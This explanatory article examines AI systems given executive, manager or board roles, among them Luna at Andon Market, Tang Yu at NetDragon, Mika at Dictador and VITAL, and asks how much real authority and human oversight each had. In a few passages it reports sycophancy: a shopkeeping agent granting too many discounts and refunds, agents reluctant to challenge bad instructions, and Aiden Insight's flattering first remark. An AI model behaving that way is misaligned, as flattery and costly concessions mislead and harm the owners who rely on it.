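# AI systems as chief executives and managers: publicity appointments and real experiments

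## What would it mean for an AI system to run a company?

An AI chief executive is an AI system that holds the top job in a business, at least in name. Since the 2010s companies have announced AI systems as chief executives or board members. The best known are probably Tang Yu at the Chinese games company NetDragon and Mika at the rum maker Dictador. Since 2025 researchers have also had language models run real shops, with real stock and customers, to see whether the shops make money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up one such shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened its own shop in the city, Andon Market, with a Claude-based system named Luna in charge.

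The press tends to call all of these systems AI bosses, though they differ greatly in what they could decide. An ordinary company, where a person holds every post, is a useful baseline for comparing them.

### Who decides what in an ordinary company

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) describes the usual division of powers in a company. It is a non-binding international standard written mainly for publicly traded companies.

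Shareholders own the company. They elect and remove board members, take a share of the profits, and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as issuing new shares or selling the whole business. If the company fails, they lose only what they invested. They do not manage the company, because a large and changing group of investors cannot vote on every purchase.

The board is a small group that acts for the company and its shareholders. It guides strategy, reviews the annual budget, oversees large investments and acquisitions, and appoints and can replace the chief executive. Its members owe the company a duty of care (to inform themselves properly before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests first). Some countries split this work between a supervisory board and a management board.

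The chief executive runs the company day to day within the strategy the board has approved, choosing senior staff, dividing the budget, and deciding which products to launch or which branches to close. A shop manager, several levels down, decides how many drinks to order, who works on Saturday, and what to tell a customer who wants a refund.

In a small firm one person may do all of this, so it is hard to separate a chief executive's role from a manager's in a single shop. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as effectively the chief executive of Andon Market because Luna chose the products and set the prices, but those are a shop manager's decisions. Luna also decided the opening hours and decor and hired the staff, according to Blooloop, which quoted Andon Labs' launch post. But Andon Labs had already decided to open a shop, where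 to put it and that it should make a profit. In a larger company, the board and the chief executive make those choices. "AI manager" is the safer term, and it covers any AI system that makes at least some of a business's operating decisions, whatever its title.

### Title, advice and delegated authority

An AI system can hold a title, advise the people who decide, or have delegated authority, which means it can make decisions within stated limits that take effect without anyone else's approval. Headlines about AI bosses treat these three roles as the same.

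An AI system that has only an executive title is a figurehead, which represents the organisation but does not make its main decisions. Any company can present an AI system as an executive on its website, but company law regulates who can sit on the board. Lawyers at Freshfields write that most European jurisdictions do not let a company transfer management authority to an AI system, though the system may sit in as an observer without a vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund elected a system called SKAI to its board in 2025, but the legal force of SKAI's vote remains in dispute, according to Huseby in *Governance in the Age of AI Leadership*.

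In the most familiar case, software gives advice, such as a sales forecast or a ranking of job applicants, and a person then chooses. The advice can have a lot of influence, and if executives follow every recommendation, the software's errors become the company's. But the executives could have refused, and they are responsible for the result.

A human chief executive has authority delegated by the board. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up tasks, so somebody has to be accountable for the outcome. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of limited delegation in which a woman named Alice allows a software agent to trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. Within those limits, the agent acts without asking her. Its permission lapses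 when the period ends, and Alice remains the accountable owner throughout.

Instructions to an AI manager are often much looser than Alice's. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents act on vague requests in ordinary language, which leaves them more discretion over how to carry out a task. A request as vague as "turn a profit" leaves open what to sell and how to treat the staff.

The verb in a headline rarely shows which of the three is present. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported a dismissal at Andon Market, but "fired" could describe either a decision that Luna carried out alone or one that Luna recommended and a person approved. The AI system's own account is no better as evidence. *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* (Sherwood News) questioned Luna as CEO, and language models readily accept a role that a question offers them.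 The deciding evidence is which of the AI system's decisions the bank, the suppliers and the owner would act on.

### Five questions about any AI boss

Five questions bring out how much power an AI manager has.

1. *Which decisions does it make?* Choosing candles for a shelf and choosing whether to open a second shop are both business decisions, at very different levels.

2. *What money can it commit?* A budget and a freedom to spend are different things. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and access to a credit card, and co-founder Lukas Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease. The same article adds that the Andon Labs operations team still approves significant purchases.

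3. *Can it bind the business by contract?* An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract itself. It may still be able to commit the company behind it, for example by placing an order on a supplier's website. At Andon Market people signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reported that the workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

4. *Who can overrule or remove it?* A board can dismiss a chief executive. An AI manager depends on whoever can rewrite its instructions, cancel its card or switch it off. Timing matters here as much as rank. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than on a draft that is still waiting in a folder.

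5. *Who is liable?* Nobody can usefully sue or fine a language model. If it sells spoiled food or underpays a worker, the claim goes to the company or to the people responsible for it, including people who never saw the decision.

An AI manager can have wide control over one part of the job and little over another. It might choose every product but have no power to pay for any of them, or it might spend freely under an owner who reads the accounts each evening and can stop it within a minute.

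### One hundred drinks

A hypothetical shop needs drinks for the coming week. A hundred cans cost $100 and will sell for $200. The owner has put up a sign saying that an AI boss runs the shop, which could mean any of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | What a person does | What commits the $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | Appears on the website as chief executive | Works out the order and places it | The person's order |
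| Advice | Forecasts sales and recommends 100 cans | Reads the forecast, then buys 100, 60 or none | The person's order |
| Approval of each order | Picks a supplier and fills in an order for 100 cans | Accepts or rejects the order | The person's acceptance |
| Free budget | Places the order, within $500 a month | Reads the accounts afterwards | The AI system's order |

Customers see the same fridge in every case, but the arrangements differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the AI system misreads the sales figures and calculates an order of 400 cans. If the system has only a title, the mistake has no effect because nobody uses its number. If it advises a buyer, the buyer will probably notice that the fridge holds only 150. If it has a free budget, the order goes straight through because $400 is below the $500 limit, and the shop ends up with 300 cans too many. The limit would have stopped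 an order for 4,000 cans, so it caps the loss, but it doesn't prevent smaller mistakes.

One compromise is to require a person to accept each order before it goes ahead. This human approval step works as long as the person reads what they accept. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. Someone who has accepted two hundred sensible orders for drinks may not check the next one carefully. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

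A second problem is that the approver sees only what the AI system proposes. If the system stops stocking water, the approver receives no order to reject. Prices and replies to customers also go unreviewed unless the owner adds an approval step for each.

The same model could give advice, place orders that a person approves, or spend a budget without approval. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Scales of this kind go back to work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*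 (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

Whether an AI system can spend freely or must follow tight approval rules shows how much risk its owner was willing to take, and is no evidence of how capable the system is.

### How a language model keeps a shop going

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To manage anything, it has to become an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. A program gives the model its instructions and the latest events, and the model writes an action, such as a search for wholesalers. The program carries out the search, adds the results to the text, and prompts the model for the next action. Running a business takes thousands of these steps, and a wrong price at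 one can distort many later ones.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives the model, including its goal. In a business, it serves some of the functions of a board because it sets what the agent is supposed to achieve, and an omission in it can affect the business for months.

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The full history of a long-running shop would exceed it, so Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent tools for writing and rereading notes on matters such as balances and expected cash flow. Notes help only if the agent finds them again. Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna wrote an employee handbook, something a human manager would be unlikely to forget doing, and months later was working without it until staff at Andon Labs pointed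 this out.

Scaffolding is the tools, memory, prompts and procedures built around a model so that it can do a job. For Anthropic's agent, it included a web search tool, a channel for talking to customers and a way to change prices at the checkout. The company attributed many of the agent's early mistakes to missing scaffolding. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a later phase, during which it kept changing the set-up. A shop's results therefore depend on both the model and its scaffolding, so one bad month is weak evidence of what the same model could do with better tools.

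Another problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and please the person it is talking to. This is mostly an irritation in a chat window, but a shop manager hears all day from people who want discounts, refunds or advances on wages, and every concession costs money. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant such requests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a sycophantic agent may also be reluctant to challenge a bad instruction from the person or AI system directing it.

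### Publicity and real power can go together

Several of these cases are both stunts and serious experiments. Barmann called Andon Market a store with no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it. That may well be fair, but Luna still ordered the stock and chose the staff, and the people who worked there had an AI manager.

In November 2026, Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company, announced "the world's first AI CEO", a system named Steve that runs small online businesses. The slogan is wrong, since others had made AI chief executives years earlier, but the company describes fairly precisely how an owner delegates decisions to Steve. Before Steve acts, a separate piece of software compares the proposed action with rules that the owner has set and others that the system has learnt. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requires the owner's approval, or blocks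 it. An owner could, for instance, let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 automatically and hold anything larger for approval. This would combine the free budget and the approval step from the drinks example.

The company also says that it will buy five startups to run "completely autonomously" on Steve. This does not fit well with the statement in the same press release that a human owner sets goals and makes business-critical decisions. The $30 rule is a better guide to Steve's authority than the slogan or the title.

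## What did Tang Yu and Mika actually decide?

NetDragon and Dictador announced their AI chief executives about a month apart in 2022. Both companies described the executive's duties, but neither mentioned a spending limit or an approval step like those Skyfall AI describes for Steve.

Interviews, company pages and annual reports give a partial account of what the two systems did. At NetDragon, software called Tang Yu processed many routine office requests. At Dictador, a robot called Mika represented the brand and reportedly helped find customers and pick artists for the bottles. The companies' announcements and management pages, and the strategy and senior staff sections of NetDragon's annual reports, mention no strategic decision by either system, no budget under its control and no signature that bound the company.

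### Tang Yu's appointment

NetDragon, a Hong Kong-listed company with its head office in Fuzhou, south-east China, makes online games and classroom technology. On 25 August 2022 it told its staff that Tang Yu was "rotating CEO", responsible for organisational management and carrying out strategy. *New Bill of Rights of the Quasi-Human* (Brodecki and Dargas-Draganik, 2023) quotes the notice, which follows the form of an ordinary staff announcement. It gives Tang Yu a start date at the company (6 September 2017) and an earlier job as vice president.

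The notice refers only to "NetDragon", but the post was at a subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft, as Business Insider reported. The listed parent company kept Liu Luyuan, its human chief executive since 2007. Some reports missed the difference, including Cheng's (2022) *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, which described Tang Yu as the rotating CEO of the parent. Arabian Business' *$10 billion Chinese gaming giant appoints world's first AI robot CEO* also greatly overstated the company's value, which Business Insider put at about HK$9 billion, or US$1.1 billion. The larger figure may come from confusing the two currencies.

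A rotating chief executive normally serves a fixed term and then hands the job to a colleague. NetDragon's notice doesn't specify a term or name a successor, and the company still used the title for Tang Yu in 2024.

Tang Yu would streamline the flow of work, improve its quality and speed, and help to develop talent and keep the workplace fair. It would also be a "real-time data hub and analytical tool" to support rational decisions in daily operations. That last duty is to advise whoever makes the decisions, a role more typical of software than of a chief executive.

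Sources differ on when Tang Yu became vice president. Superpixel's *IT Company China Officially Employed First Ever AI CEO* gives 2017, while NetDragon gives 2018 in an article about a 2024 award. The staff notice is consistent with both, because it gives the date Tang Yu started work, not the date of the vice-presidency. Either way, NetDragon had been presenting Tang Yu as an executive for years before the appointment that made the name famous.

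### What the software did

The best evidence of real work is a set of figures that NetDragon gave Cheng in December 2022. The company credited the work to "the AI team that Tang is in", so the figures cover more than one system. The team had helped with more than 300,000 pending matters, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and completed around 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. It also handled 90% of the company's reviews of leave requests.

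Some of this may count as delegated authority. If an employee asks for two days off and the software approves the request because the allowance covers it, without a manager looking at it, the software has made a small decision that takes effect. Many companies have payroll and expenses systems that do the same, but they don't call those systems executives.

The rewards and demerits would matter more, because a demerit could presumably affect someone's pay or prospects. But "completed" could mean that the software chose whom to punish, applied a fixed rule about lateness, or just recorded a penalty that a manager had already decided on. NetDragon's figures don't distinguish between these, and only the first would be much like a human boss's judgement.

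In the same article, Yu Le, the head of NetDragon's digital human programme, gave the clearest statement about Tang Yu's abilities. More than three months after the appointment, Yu said that Tang Yu still needed to accumulate data for a long time before it could learn and make decisions independently. The statement deserves a lot of weight because it came from the person in charge of the programme and went against the company's own publicity.

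Yu also said that when the data showed someone had been working longer hours or performing less well, Tang Yu would talk to the employee "in a caring way" and also send a report to the employee's leaders. Those leaders were people, and they presumably decided what to do about the report.

NetDragon's later figures about Tang Yu are less impressive than they look. In 2024 an industry forum in Guangzhou named Tang Yu China's best virtual employee of the year, an award meant to promote products and services based on digital humans. In its article about the award, NetDragon cited over 300,000 approval forms and nearly 500,000 reminders, the same round numbers as in December 2022. The company was probably reusing an old count; otherwise, the work had almost stopped. NetDragon also said that Tang Yu and its team mentored over 40,000 colleagues a year, although the company had only 5,135 employees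 at the end of 2022. The number makes sense if it counts training sessions, about eight per employee.

Tang Yu's avatar also seems to be separate from the approvals software. *Humanoid Robots in Managerial Positions* (Skubis and Wodarski, 2023) cites a French television report in which anyone wearing the right equipment could play the avatar. A picture of Tang Yu chatting with an employee is therefore poor evidence of what the software could do, since a person may have been supplying the movements and perhaps the words.

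AI did become more important at NetDragon, though the company describes using it as an ordinary tool. NetDragon's *Annual Report* (2025) describes the use of models such as GPT-4, Claude and Qwen in making games, and credits the company's AI strategy with cutting staff costs by nearly RMB 100 million in 2024. For personnel work, the company wrote that it was exploring AI "pre-evaluation" and "pre-decision", with data to support management's decisions, and the prefix "pre-" suggests that a person still makes the final decision.

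### The people who ran the subsidiary

The section on directors and senior management in NetDragon's *Annual Report 2022* has no entry for Tang Yu. It lists Zheng Hui as chairman and legal representative of Fujian NetDragon, and the 2024 report lists Zheng Yicheng in both roles. In China, a company's legal representative is the person with the formal power to act in its name and bind it, for example by signing a contract.

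NetDragon presented its 2022 results to investors seven months after Tang Yu's appointment. The transcript lists the hosts as the vice chairman, the chief financial officer, a senior vice president and the head of Promethean, a subsidiary that makes classroom screens (GuruFocus, 2023). The company didn't put Tang Yu forward, although investors would expect to question a chief executive who had taken charge of the main Chinese business.

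For a while, NetDragon presented Tang Yu alongside its human managers. Brodecki and Dargas-Draganik found Tang Yu's biography on the company's management page in October 2022. By 2026, NetDragon's *Management Team* page listed only people, with Zheng Yicheng as "Chief Executive Director" of the subsidiary. Meta-Guide's *NetDragon's Four Year Experiment with Tang Yu as China's Only Virtual CEO* found no report of a removal or resignation, so Tang Yu may well still have the title. However, this is a weak source that gets the name of the parent's chief executive wrong.

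### Did the appointment raise the share price?

In March 2023 Business Insider reported that NetDragon's shares had risen 10% in six months and had outperformed the Hang Seng Index, which tracks large companies listed in Hong Kong. The article mentioned both the appointment and the price rise without claiming that one had caused the other. Other writers soon connected the two. The Independent's *Company that made an AI its chief executive sees stocks climb* described the robot itself as outperforming the index. Skubis and Wodarski went further, writing that Tang Yu had increased the company's value by up to 10%, a claim they took from a technology website.

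The size of the rise depends on the dates. ThePrint reported an increase of over 18% between August 2022 and February 2023, while the index fell by 2.8%, a gap of about 21 percentage points. Comparing the two accounts for movements in the whole Hong Kong market, but not for anything that affected only NetDragon or similar companies.

A gap of this size is also unremarkable for a single company. If the shares had a volatility of 40% a year, which is plausible for a mid-sized technology company, a typical six-month swing (one standard deviation) would be 40% × √(6/12), or about 28%, because volatility grows with the square root of time. A 10% rise is roughly a third of that, and even the 21-point gap is well within it.

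Investors had several other reasons to buy. In the month of the appointment, NetDragon declared a special dividend of HK$0.50 a share. Its education revenue rose by 34% in 2022 to a record RMB 4.3 billion. ChatGPT's release that November also made investors keener on companies with any connection to AI.

An event study would be a better test. It would estimate how NetDragon's shares usually moved with the market, then compare that prediction with what they did in the few days around 25 August 2022. The difference is the abnormal return:

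abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares normally follow the market, and α is their average return when the market is flat. A large abnormal return would be some evidence that investors liked the news, although the special dividend could also explain it if the company announced it in the same few days. The return wouldn't show that Tang Yu managed anything well, because a popular advertisement could have the same effect.

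Anyone who credits Tang Yu with the early rise should also look at what happened next.

| Year | Revenue (RMB million) | Profit for shareholders (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,036 | 1,062 |
| 2022 | 7,866 | 834 |
| 2023 | 7,101 | 550 |
| 2024 | 6,047 | 311 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 151 |

Profit fell every year from the appointment onwards, and in 2025 it was less than a fifth of its 2022 level. According to Meta-Guide, the shares traded at 8 to 10 Hong Kong dollars in April 2026, compared with 14 to 16 around the time of the announcement. The reasoning behind the 10% claim would also make Tang Yu responsible for these declines.

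Blaming Tang Yu for NetDragon's weaker results in 2024 would be just as unfair. The company attributed much of the fall to its overseas education subsidiary, Mynd.ai, which was struggling with uncertain school budgets, and to changes to its main game. A one-off tax charge of RMB 335 million also cut that year's profit. NetDragon (2026) then reported a 48% rise in operating profit for the second half of 2025, which the company put down to cost cuts. None of these results can be used to judge Tang Yu, because nothing connects them to any decision Tang Yu made.

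### Mika's job at Dictador

Dictador sells expensive aged rum from a distillery in Cartagena, Colombia, and has its European business in Poland, which is why some reports call it Colombian and others Polish. Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company known for the talking robot Sophia, built Dictador's robot, Mika, as a more advanced version of Sophia's design.

Dictador (2022) announced that Mika would be the company's "official face" and a board member responsible for a project called Arthouse Spirits DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that pools assets and usually makes decisions by a vote among holders of its digital tokens. Software on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, records the votes and can carry out the results automatically. The word "autonomous" refers to these automatic rules, not to AI.

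The Arthouse Spirits DAO had a treasury of old and rare rum that Dictador valued at over US$50 million, the largest sum connected with either AI chief executive. Dictador said in its announcement that a closed community of wealthy individuals and investors ran the treasury, while Mika's job was to look after the project and talk to that community on the company's behalf. The benefits of joining included the chance to "meet and hang out with Mika".

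By March 2023, Dictador was describing Mika's responsibilities as "data insight, strategic provocation and DAO community liaison". The meaning of "strategic provocation" is unclear, but a liaison's role is to pass messages between decision-makers rather than to make decisions.

Later that year, IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company* described Mika as an "experimental CEO" that identified possible clients and selected artists to design bottle labels. Choosing an artist for a luxury bottle is a real business decision, since the design is a large part of what the buyer pays for. But the reports leave out how the selection worked. Mika's software might have searched widely and picked someone whom Dictador then hired without further discussion. It might equally have ranked five artists whom the marketing staff already liked, in which case it was only giving advice.

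*Meet Mika* (Dixit, 2023) cites Marek Szoldrowski, the president of Dictador Europe, as saying that human executives would still make the major decisions and that Mika would not dismiss anyone. It also quotes the robot as saying it is always on and "ready to make executive decisions". Szoldrowski's account is more credible, because he is a senior manager with little to gain from playing down Mika's role.

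Dictador's *Mika*, a later, undated page, contradicts this. It calls the robot "not just a symbolic figurehead" and a "fully operational executive" that makes key decisions in marketing, branding and online sales. Mika's role may have grown after 2023, but the page doesn't describe any decision in enough detail to check. Its most specific example is that Mika "helped facilitate" partnerships with artists such as Richard Orlinski. That help could have ranged from choosing Orlinski to appearing in a photograph.

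Mika's conversation is weak evidence of whether it makes decisions. Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO* described the robot as a research project between Hanson Robotics and Dictador, and its reporter noticed a "significant delay" before each answer. Either slow speech processing or a person typing the answers could explain the delay. Skubis and Wodarski write that Sophia can deliver speeches people wrote in advance and can also answer questions through a chatbot. If Mika works similarly, a person may have written its fluent speeches about strategy.

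### The dates and the "world's first" claims

Reports give different start dates for Mika, mostly because they refer to different events. Dictador says it signed a contract on 30 August 2022, that Mika began work on 1 September, and that it announced the appointment on 27 September. Much of the press coverage came in the autumn of 2023, and some of it treated the appointment as new. On the same page, Skubis and Wodarski date the worldwide news of the appointment to September 2023 and the contract to August 2022.

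Tang Yu was appointed first. NetDragon's notice took effect on 25 August, five days before Dictador's contract and about a month before Dictador's announcement. Dictador claimed the first AI robot chief executive "of a global company", which it can defend on the grounds that Mika is a physical robot appointed to head the whole firm, while Tang Yu is an animated character appointed to head a subsidiary. NetDragon's supporters could answer that Tang Yu had already been a vice president for years. Other companies had announced AI systems as board members in the 2010s, so neither company was the first to name software as one of its leaders.

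### Why the companies did it

NetDragon justified Tang Yu's appointment mostly on grounds of efficiency. Its chairman, Liu Dejian, called AI the future of corporate management and hoped the appointment would attract talented people from around the world. Yu Le argued that Tang Yu freed staff from paperwork and that many employees were more willing to bring it their demands and suggestions.

That last point is plausible, since people may find it easier to complain to software that can't take offence. But this software also reported employees' hours and performance to their leaders, and an employee who knew that might prefer to complain to a person. NetDragon could have got the other benefits, such as quicker leave approvals, without giving the software a title.

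The title makes more sense as a way to attract attention. NetDragon was building its own digital humans, and an animated chief executive demonstrates them well. Dictador, which sells rum to collectors and benefits financially from publicity, was open about its motives. It described the appointment as a sign of the brand's passion for new technology and quoted a professor of luxury strategy who thought it would inspire "digitally native, young, and trendsetting" customers.

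Publicity is also part of a real chief executive's job, though an executive who does nothing else is a figurehead. NetDragon's report for 2022 describes Liu Luyuan as the company's spokesman, who deals with government departments and the media. Mika did some of that work for Dictador and, judging by the coverage, did it rather well.

Both companies also argued that a machine would be more objective than a person. The claim for Mika was that its decisions were based on data and free of personal bias. Software has no career to protect, which may help in some cases. But people at Dictador chose the data and the goals. A system that ranks artists by past sales, for example, will favour artists who are already famous.

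### A comparison based on company statements

Skubis and Wodarski set out to compare Tang Yu and Mika by their tasks, decision-making and relations with humans. They used company websites, news articles, video interviews and other reports. They don't describe speaking to anyone who worked with either system or seeing internal records.

The result is mainly a comparison of two job descriptions. A table lists each system's type, position, company, industry, country, date of introduction and tasks. Mika's tasks closely follow Dictador's announcement and include "embodying Dictador's vision of impacting the future". They also include overseeing the treasury of rare rum, although Dictador had written that a community of investors ran it.

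Skubis and Wodarski concluded from these lists that Mika's decisions involve emotional and strategic aspects, while Tang Yu's are data-driven and analytical, but they don't give an example of a decision by either system. A rum brand that uses rebellion in its marketing and a software company that promotes efficiency would describe their robots in these ways regardless of what the robots did. The paper's definition of a humanoid robot also doesn't fit Tang Yu. It comes from an international standard under which a humanoid robot has a body, head and limbs, and Tang Yu is an image on a screen.

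Their view that both systems need human oversight is sensible. They list four forms of it from a European Commission paper: a person reviews each decision before it takes effect, a person can step in afterwards, a person watches in real time and can stop the system, or designers build limits into the system. They don't work out which of these applied to Mika or Tang Yu. Doing so would have shown how much authority each system had.

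Brodecki and Dargas-Draganik were even more trusting. They described no test of Tang Yu, but judged its cognitive abilities to be "far exceeding those of the human brain" and predicted a large effect on management strategy. A reader of both papers could easily think research had confirmed the companies' claims, when much of that research repeats them.

### The five questions applied

The five questions about any AI boss give similar answers for the two systems.

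| Question | Tang Yu | Mika |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does it make? | Possibly routine approvals, such as leave | Possibly the choice of artists; humans keep the major decisions |
| What money can it commit? | No published budget | No published budget; investors run the rum treasury |
| Can it bind the business by contract? | The legal representative, a person, can | Nothing published indicates that it can |
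| Who can overrule or remove it? | NetDragon's board and executives | Dictador's executives |
| Who is liable? | NetDragon and the people who manage it | Dictador and the people who manage it |

Tang Yu probably had more delegated authority than Mika, even though Mika had the grander title and a physical body. Tang Yu approved thousands of routine leave requests, each of which affected somebody, whereas Mika may only have recommended artists.

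The entries on money are the least certain, because either company could have a private arrangement it hasn't described. For instance, NetDragon might let the software approve expense claims below some limit. Such an arrangement would be easy to disclose and would support the company's claims far better than an award for virtual employees, so the fact that NetDragon hasn't disclosed one is some evidence that none exists.

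Mika couldn't be a party to its "contract" with Dictador, so the other party was presumably Hanson Robotics or some other company, if the agreement was enforceable at all. A human chief executive with a contract can claim unpaid wages or sue for unfair dismissal, but if Dictador switched Mika off, only the robot's supplier might have a complaint.

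## Has an AI system ever held a vote on a board?

NetDragon and Dictador gave AI systems executive titles. Other organisations have tried to give them a place in the boardroom. The best-known attempts are VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures in Hong Kong (2014), Alicia T. at Tieto in Finland (2016), Aiden Insight at IHC in Abu Dhabi (2024) and SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna in Kazakhstan (2025).

SKAI is the only one of these systems whose owner still describes it as a voting board member, and it is doubtful whether its vote counts in law. There seems to be no public report of any of the systems casting a vote that changed a decision. VITAL probably had the most effect on what its company did, although the firm's managing partner later described the system as an observer.

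### Who may be a director

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires company directors to be human beings. Under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law, a board consists of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Software doesn't qualify even where the rules are looser. Hong Kong, for instance, lets some private companies appoint another company as a director, but software, unlike a company, isn't a legal person that can own property and sue.

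Finnish law has the same effect, but less directly. *Is There Room on Your Board for AI?* (2018), by the Helsinki law firm Castrén & Snellman, explains that the Companies Act doesn't expressly require directors to be human, but only because everyone took this for granted. It concludes that an AI system can't be a full board member and that the people who make a decision remain responsible for it. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies also reserves board seats for individuals, although a separate statute governs Samruk-Kazyna.

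These rules matter because shareholders can sue a director who neglects their duties, and in many countries a court can ban that person from other boards, but neither threat affects software.

A company can avoid the problem by appointing an observer, who attends meetings and joins the discussion but doesn't vote. In 2019 a US appeals court considered whether investors could sue such observers, as they can sue directors, over false statements in share offering documents. The judges ruled two to one that a non-voting observer is neither a director nor someone with similar functions, according to the law firm Troutman (2019). The case concerned human observers, but it suggests that a cautious company would prefer this role for an AI system because an observer has no power that the law needs to regulate.

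### VITAL: a vote that turned out to be a veto

Deep Knowledge Ventures invested in biotechnology companies, especially those working on ageing. The firm promised software called VITAL "an equal vote on investment decisions" in *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014). VITAL searched databases of life science companies for financing trends and tried to predict which investments would succeed.

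The firm called this machine learning, but in the same announcement an analyst at Aging Analytics, the British company that licensed out the software, said that much of the necessary data was not public and that the programmers had used fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth, so a patent position can count as "fairly strong" and not just strong or weak. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* quotes Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures as saying, "It's not what you'd call AI at this stage".

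The firm also said that it had already used VITAL to inform two investments, although it had licensed the software only eight days earlier. The firm may have had access before the licence. Otherwise, it must have started using VITAL very late in both decisions, since investors usually spend weeks or months examining a start-up.

Romanek (2014), in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!*, understood within days that VITAL was not on the board. Romanek also asked why the managers couldn't use the software themselves and report the results to the directors, a question worth asking about every system in this section.

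Dmitry Kaminskiy, the managing partner, gave the newspaper Nikkei a revised account in 2017, reproduced in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He said VITAL was "a member of our board with observer status", but the board had agreed not to make any investment without VITAL's support. Kaminskiy later told Kahn (2019), in *Learning to love the bot*, that the algorithm had served mostly as a veto.

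VITAL was supposed to be the sixth board member, so with only a vote, it would have lost whenever the five human directors agreed. A veto gave it more power, because it could block an investment that all five wanted. It couldn't make the firm buy anything, though, and the directors could end the arrangement whenever they chose. By 2019 the firm had changed its focus and no longer used VITAL.

Kaminskiy credited VITAL with saving the fund from collapse by keeping it out of "overhyped projects". The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* repeats this as fact, but the evidence is weak. Kaminskiy said the team had found patterns that predicted failure but none that predicted success. By his figure, about 96% of drugs in the sector fail in clinical trials, so a program that rejected every drug would be right about 96% of the time but useless to an investor. Judging VITAL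 requires knowing how many of the successful 4% it would have rejected, and the firm doesn't appear to have published that.

People kept repeating the original announcement after Kaminskiy corrected it. In March 2019 Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, told a governance conference that VITAL was "still on the board", according to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* still credits VITAL with full voting power, though it adds that the algorithm was just a faster data analyst.

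### Alicia T.: a vote on a management team

Tieto, a Finnish IT company, appointed an AI system called Alicia T. to the leadership team of its new data-driven businesses unit. The announcement, reprinted in Electronic Specifier's *AI appointed to the leadership of data-driven businesses unit*, described Alicia T. as a "full-fledged member" with "the capacity to cast votes". But this team ran only that unit. Tieto had a separate leadership team for the whole company, and the members it announced in 2016 were people (Tieto, 2016).

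Tieto could offer this vote because the Finnish rule on directors applies to company boards, not to meetings of a unit's managers. For the same reason, the vote probably had little force, since the head of a business unit can normally ignore how its managers vote.

Managers could ask Alicia T. questions in conversation, and its job was to support decisions with data and suggest new ideas. Tieto admitted at once that it was "a basic construction" and that the developers were using it to test conversational technology. A few months later, Tieto (2017) said it had made the appointment to study the effects of data-driven decision-making. It didn't report any findings or mention a decision that Alicia T. had influenced.

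Tieto also gave students at Aalto University six hours to invent a physical form for its new manager. According to Aalto University's *Aaltonaut product development kicks off with AI design*, their ideas included holograms, light signals and the wisdom of an owl, and the winning team received a scratchcard. The company clearly enjoyed the publicity, but it was more open than Deep Knowledge Ventures about running an experiment.

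### Aiden Insight: an observer from the start

The conglomerate IHC, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, created the post of "AI Observer" for its system Aiden Insight, whose duties included analysing business and market data, assessing risks and monitoring compliance (IHC, 2024). IHC never claimed that Aiden could vote, but *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) described it as the first AI board member in the Middle East.

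Aiden attended its first meeting on 6 May 2024. IHC (2024) reported that Aiden analysed the group's performance, recommended ways to increase revenue and gave a plan to cut costs. The company also published a comment in Aiden's name, praising IHC's "robust growth" and its skilful navigation of "a complex financial landscape". Aiden's first public remark flattered the company, so Aiden isn't a promising source of independent criticism.

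By February 2025 Aiden was providing a dashboard with financial data from every IHC subsidiary, and board members could ask it questions by voice. IHC (2025) quoted its chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, as saying that senior executives had implemented Aiden's recommendations. Aiden may have had considerable influence, but IHC didn't name any of the recommendations, and in practice Aiden was an adviser whose recommendations the executives were free to refuse.

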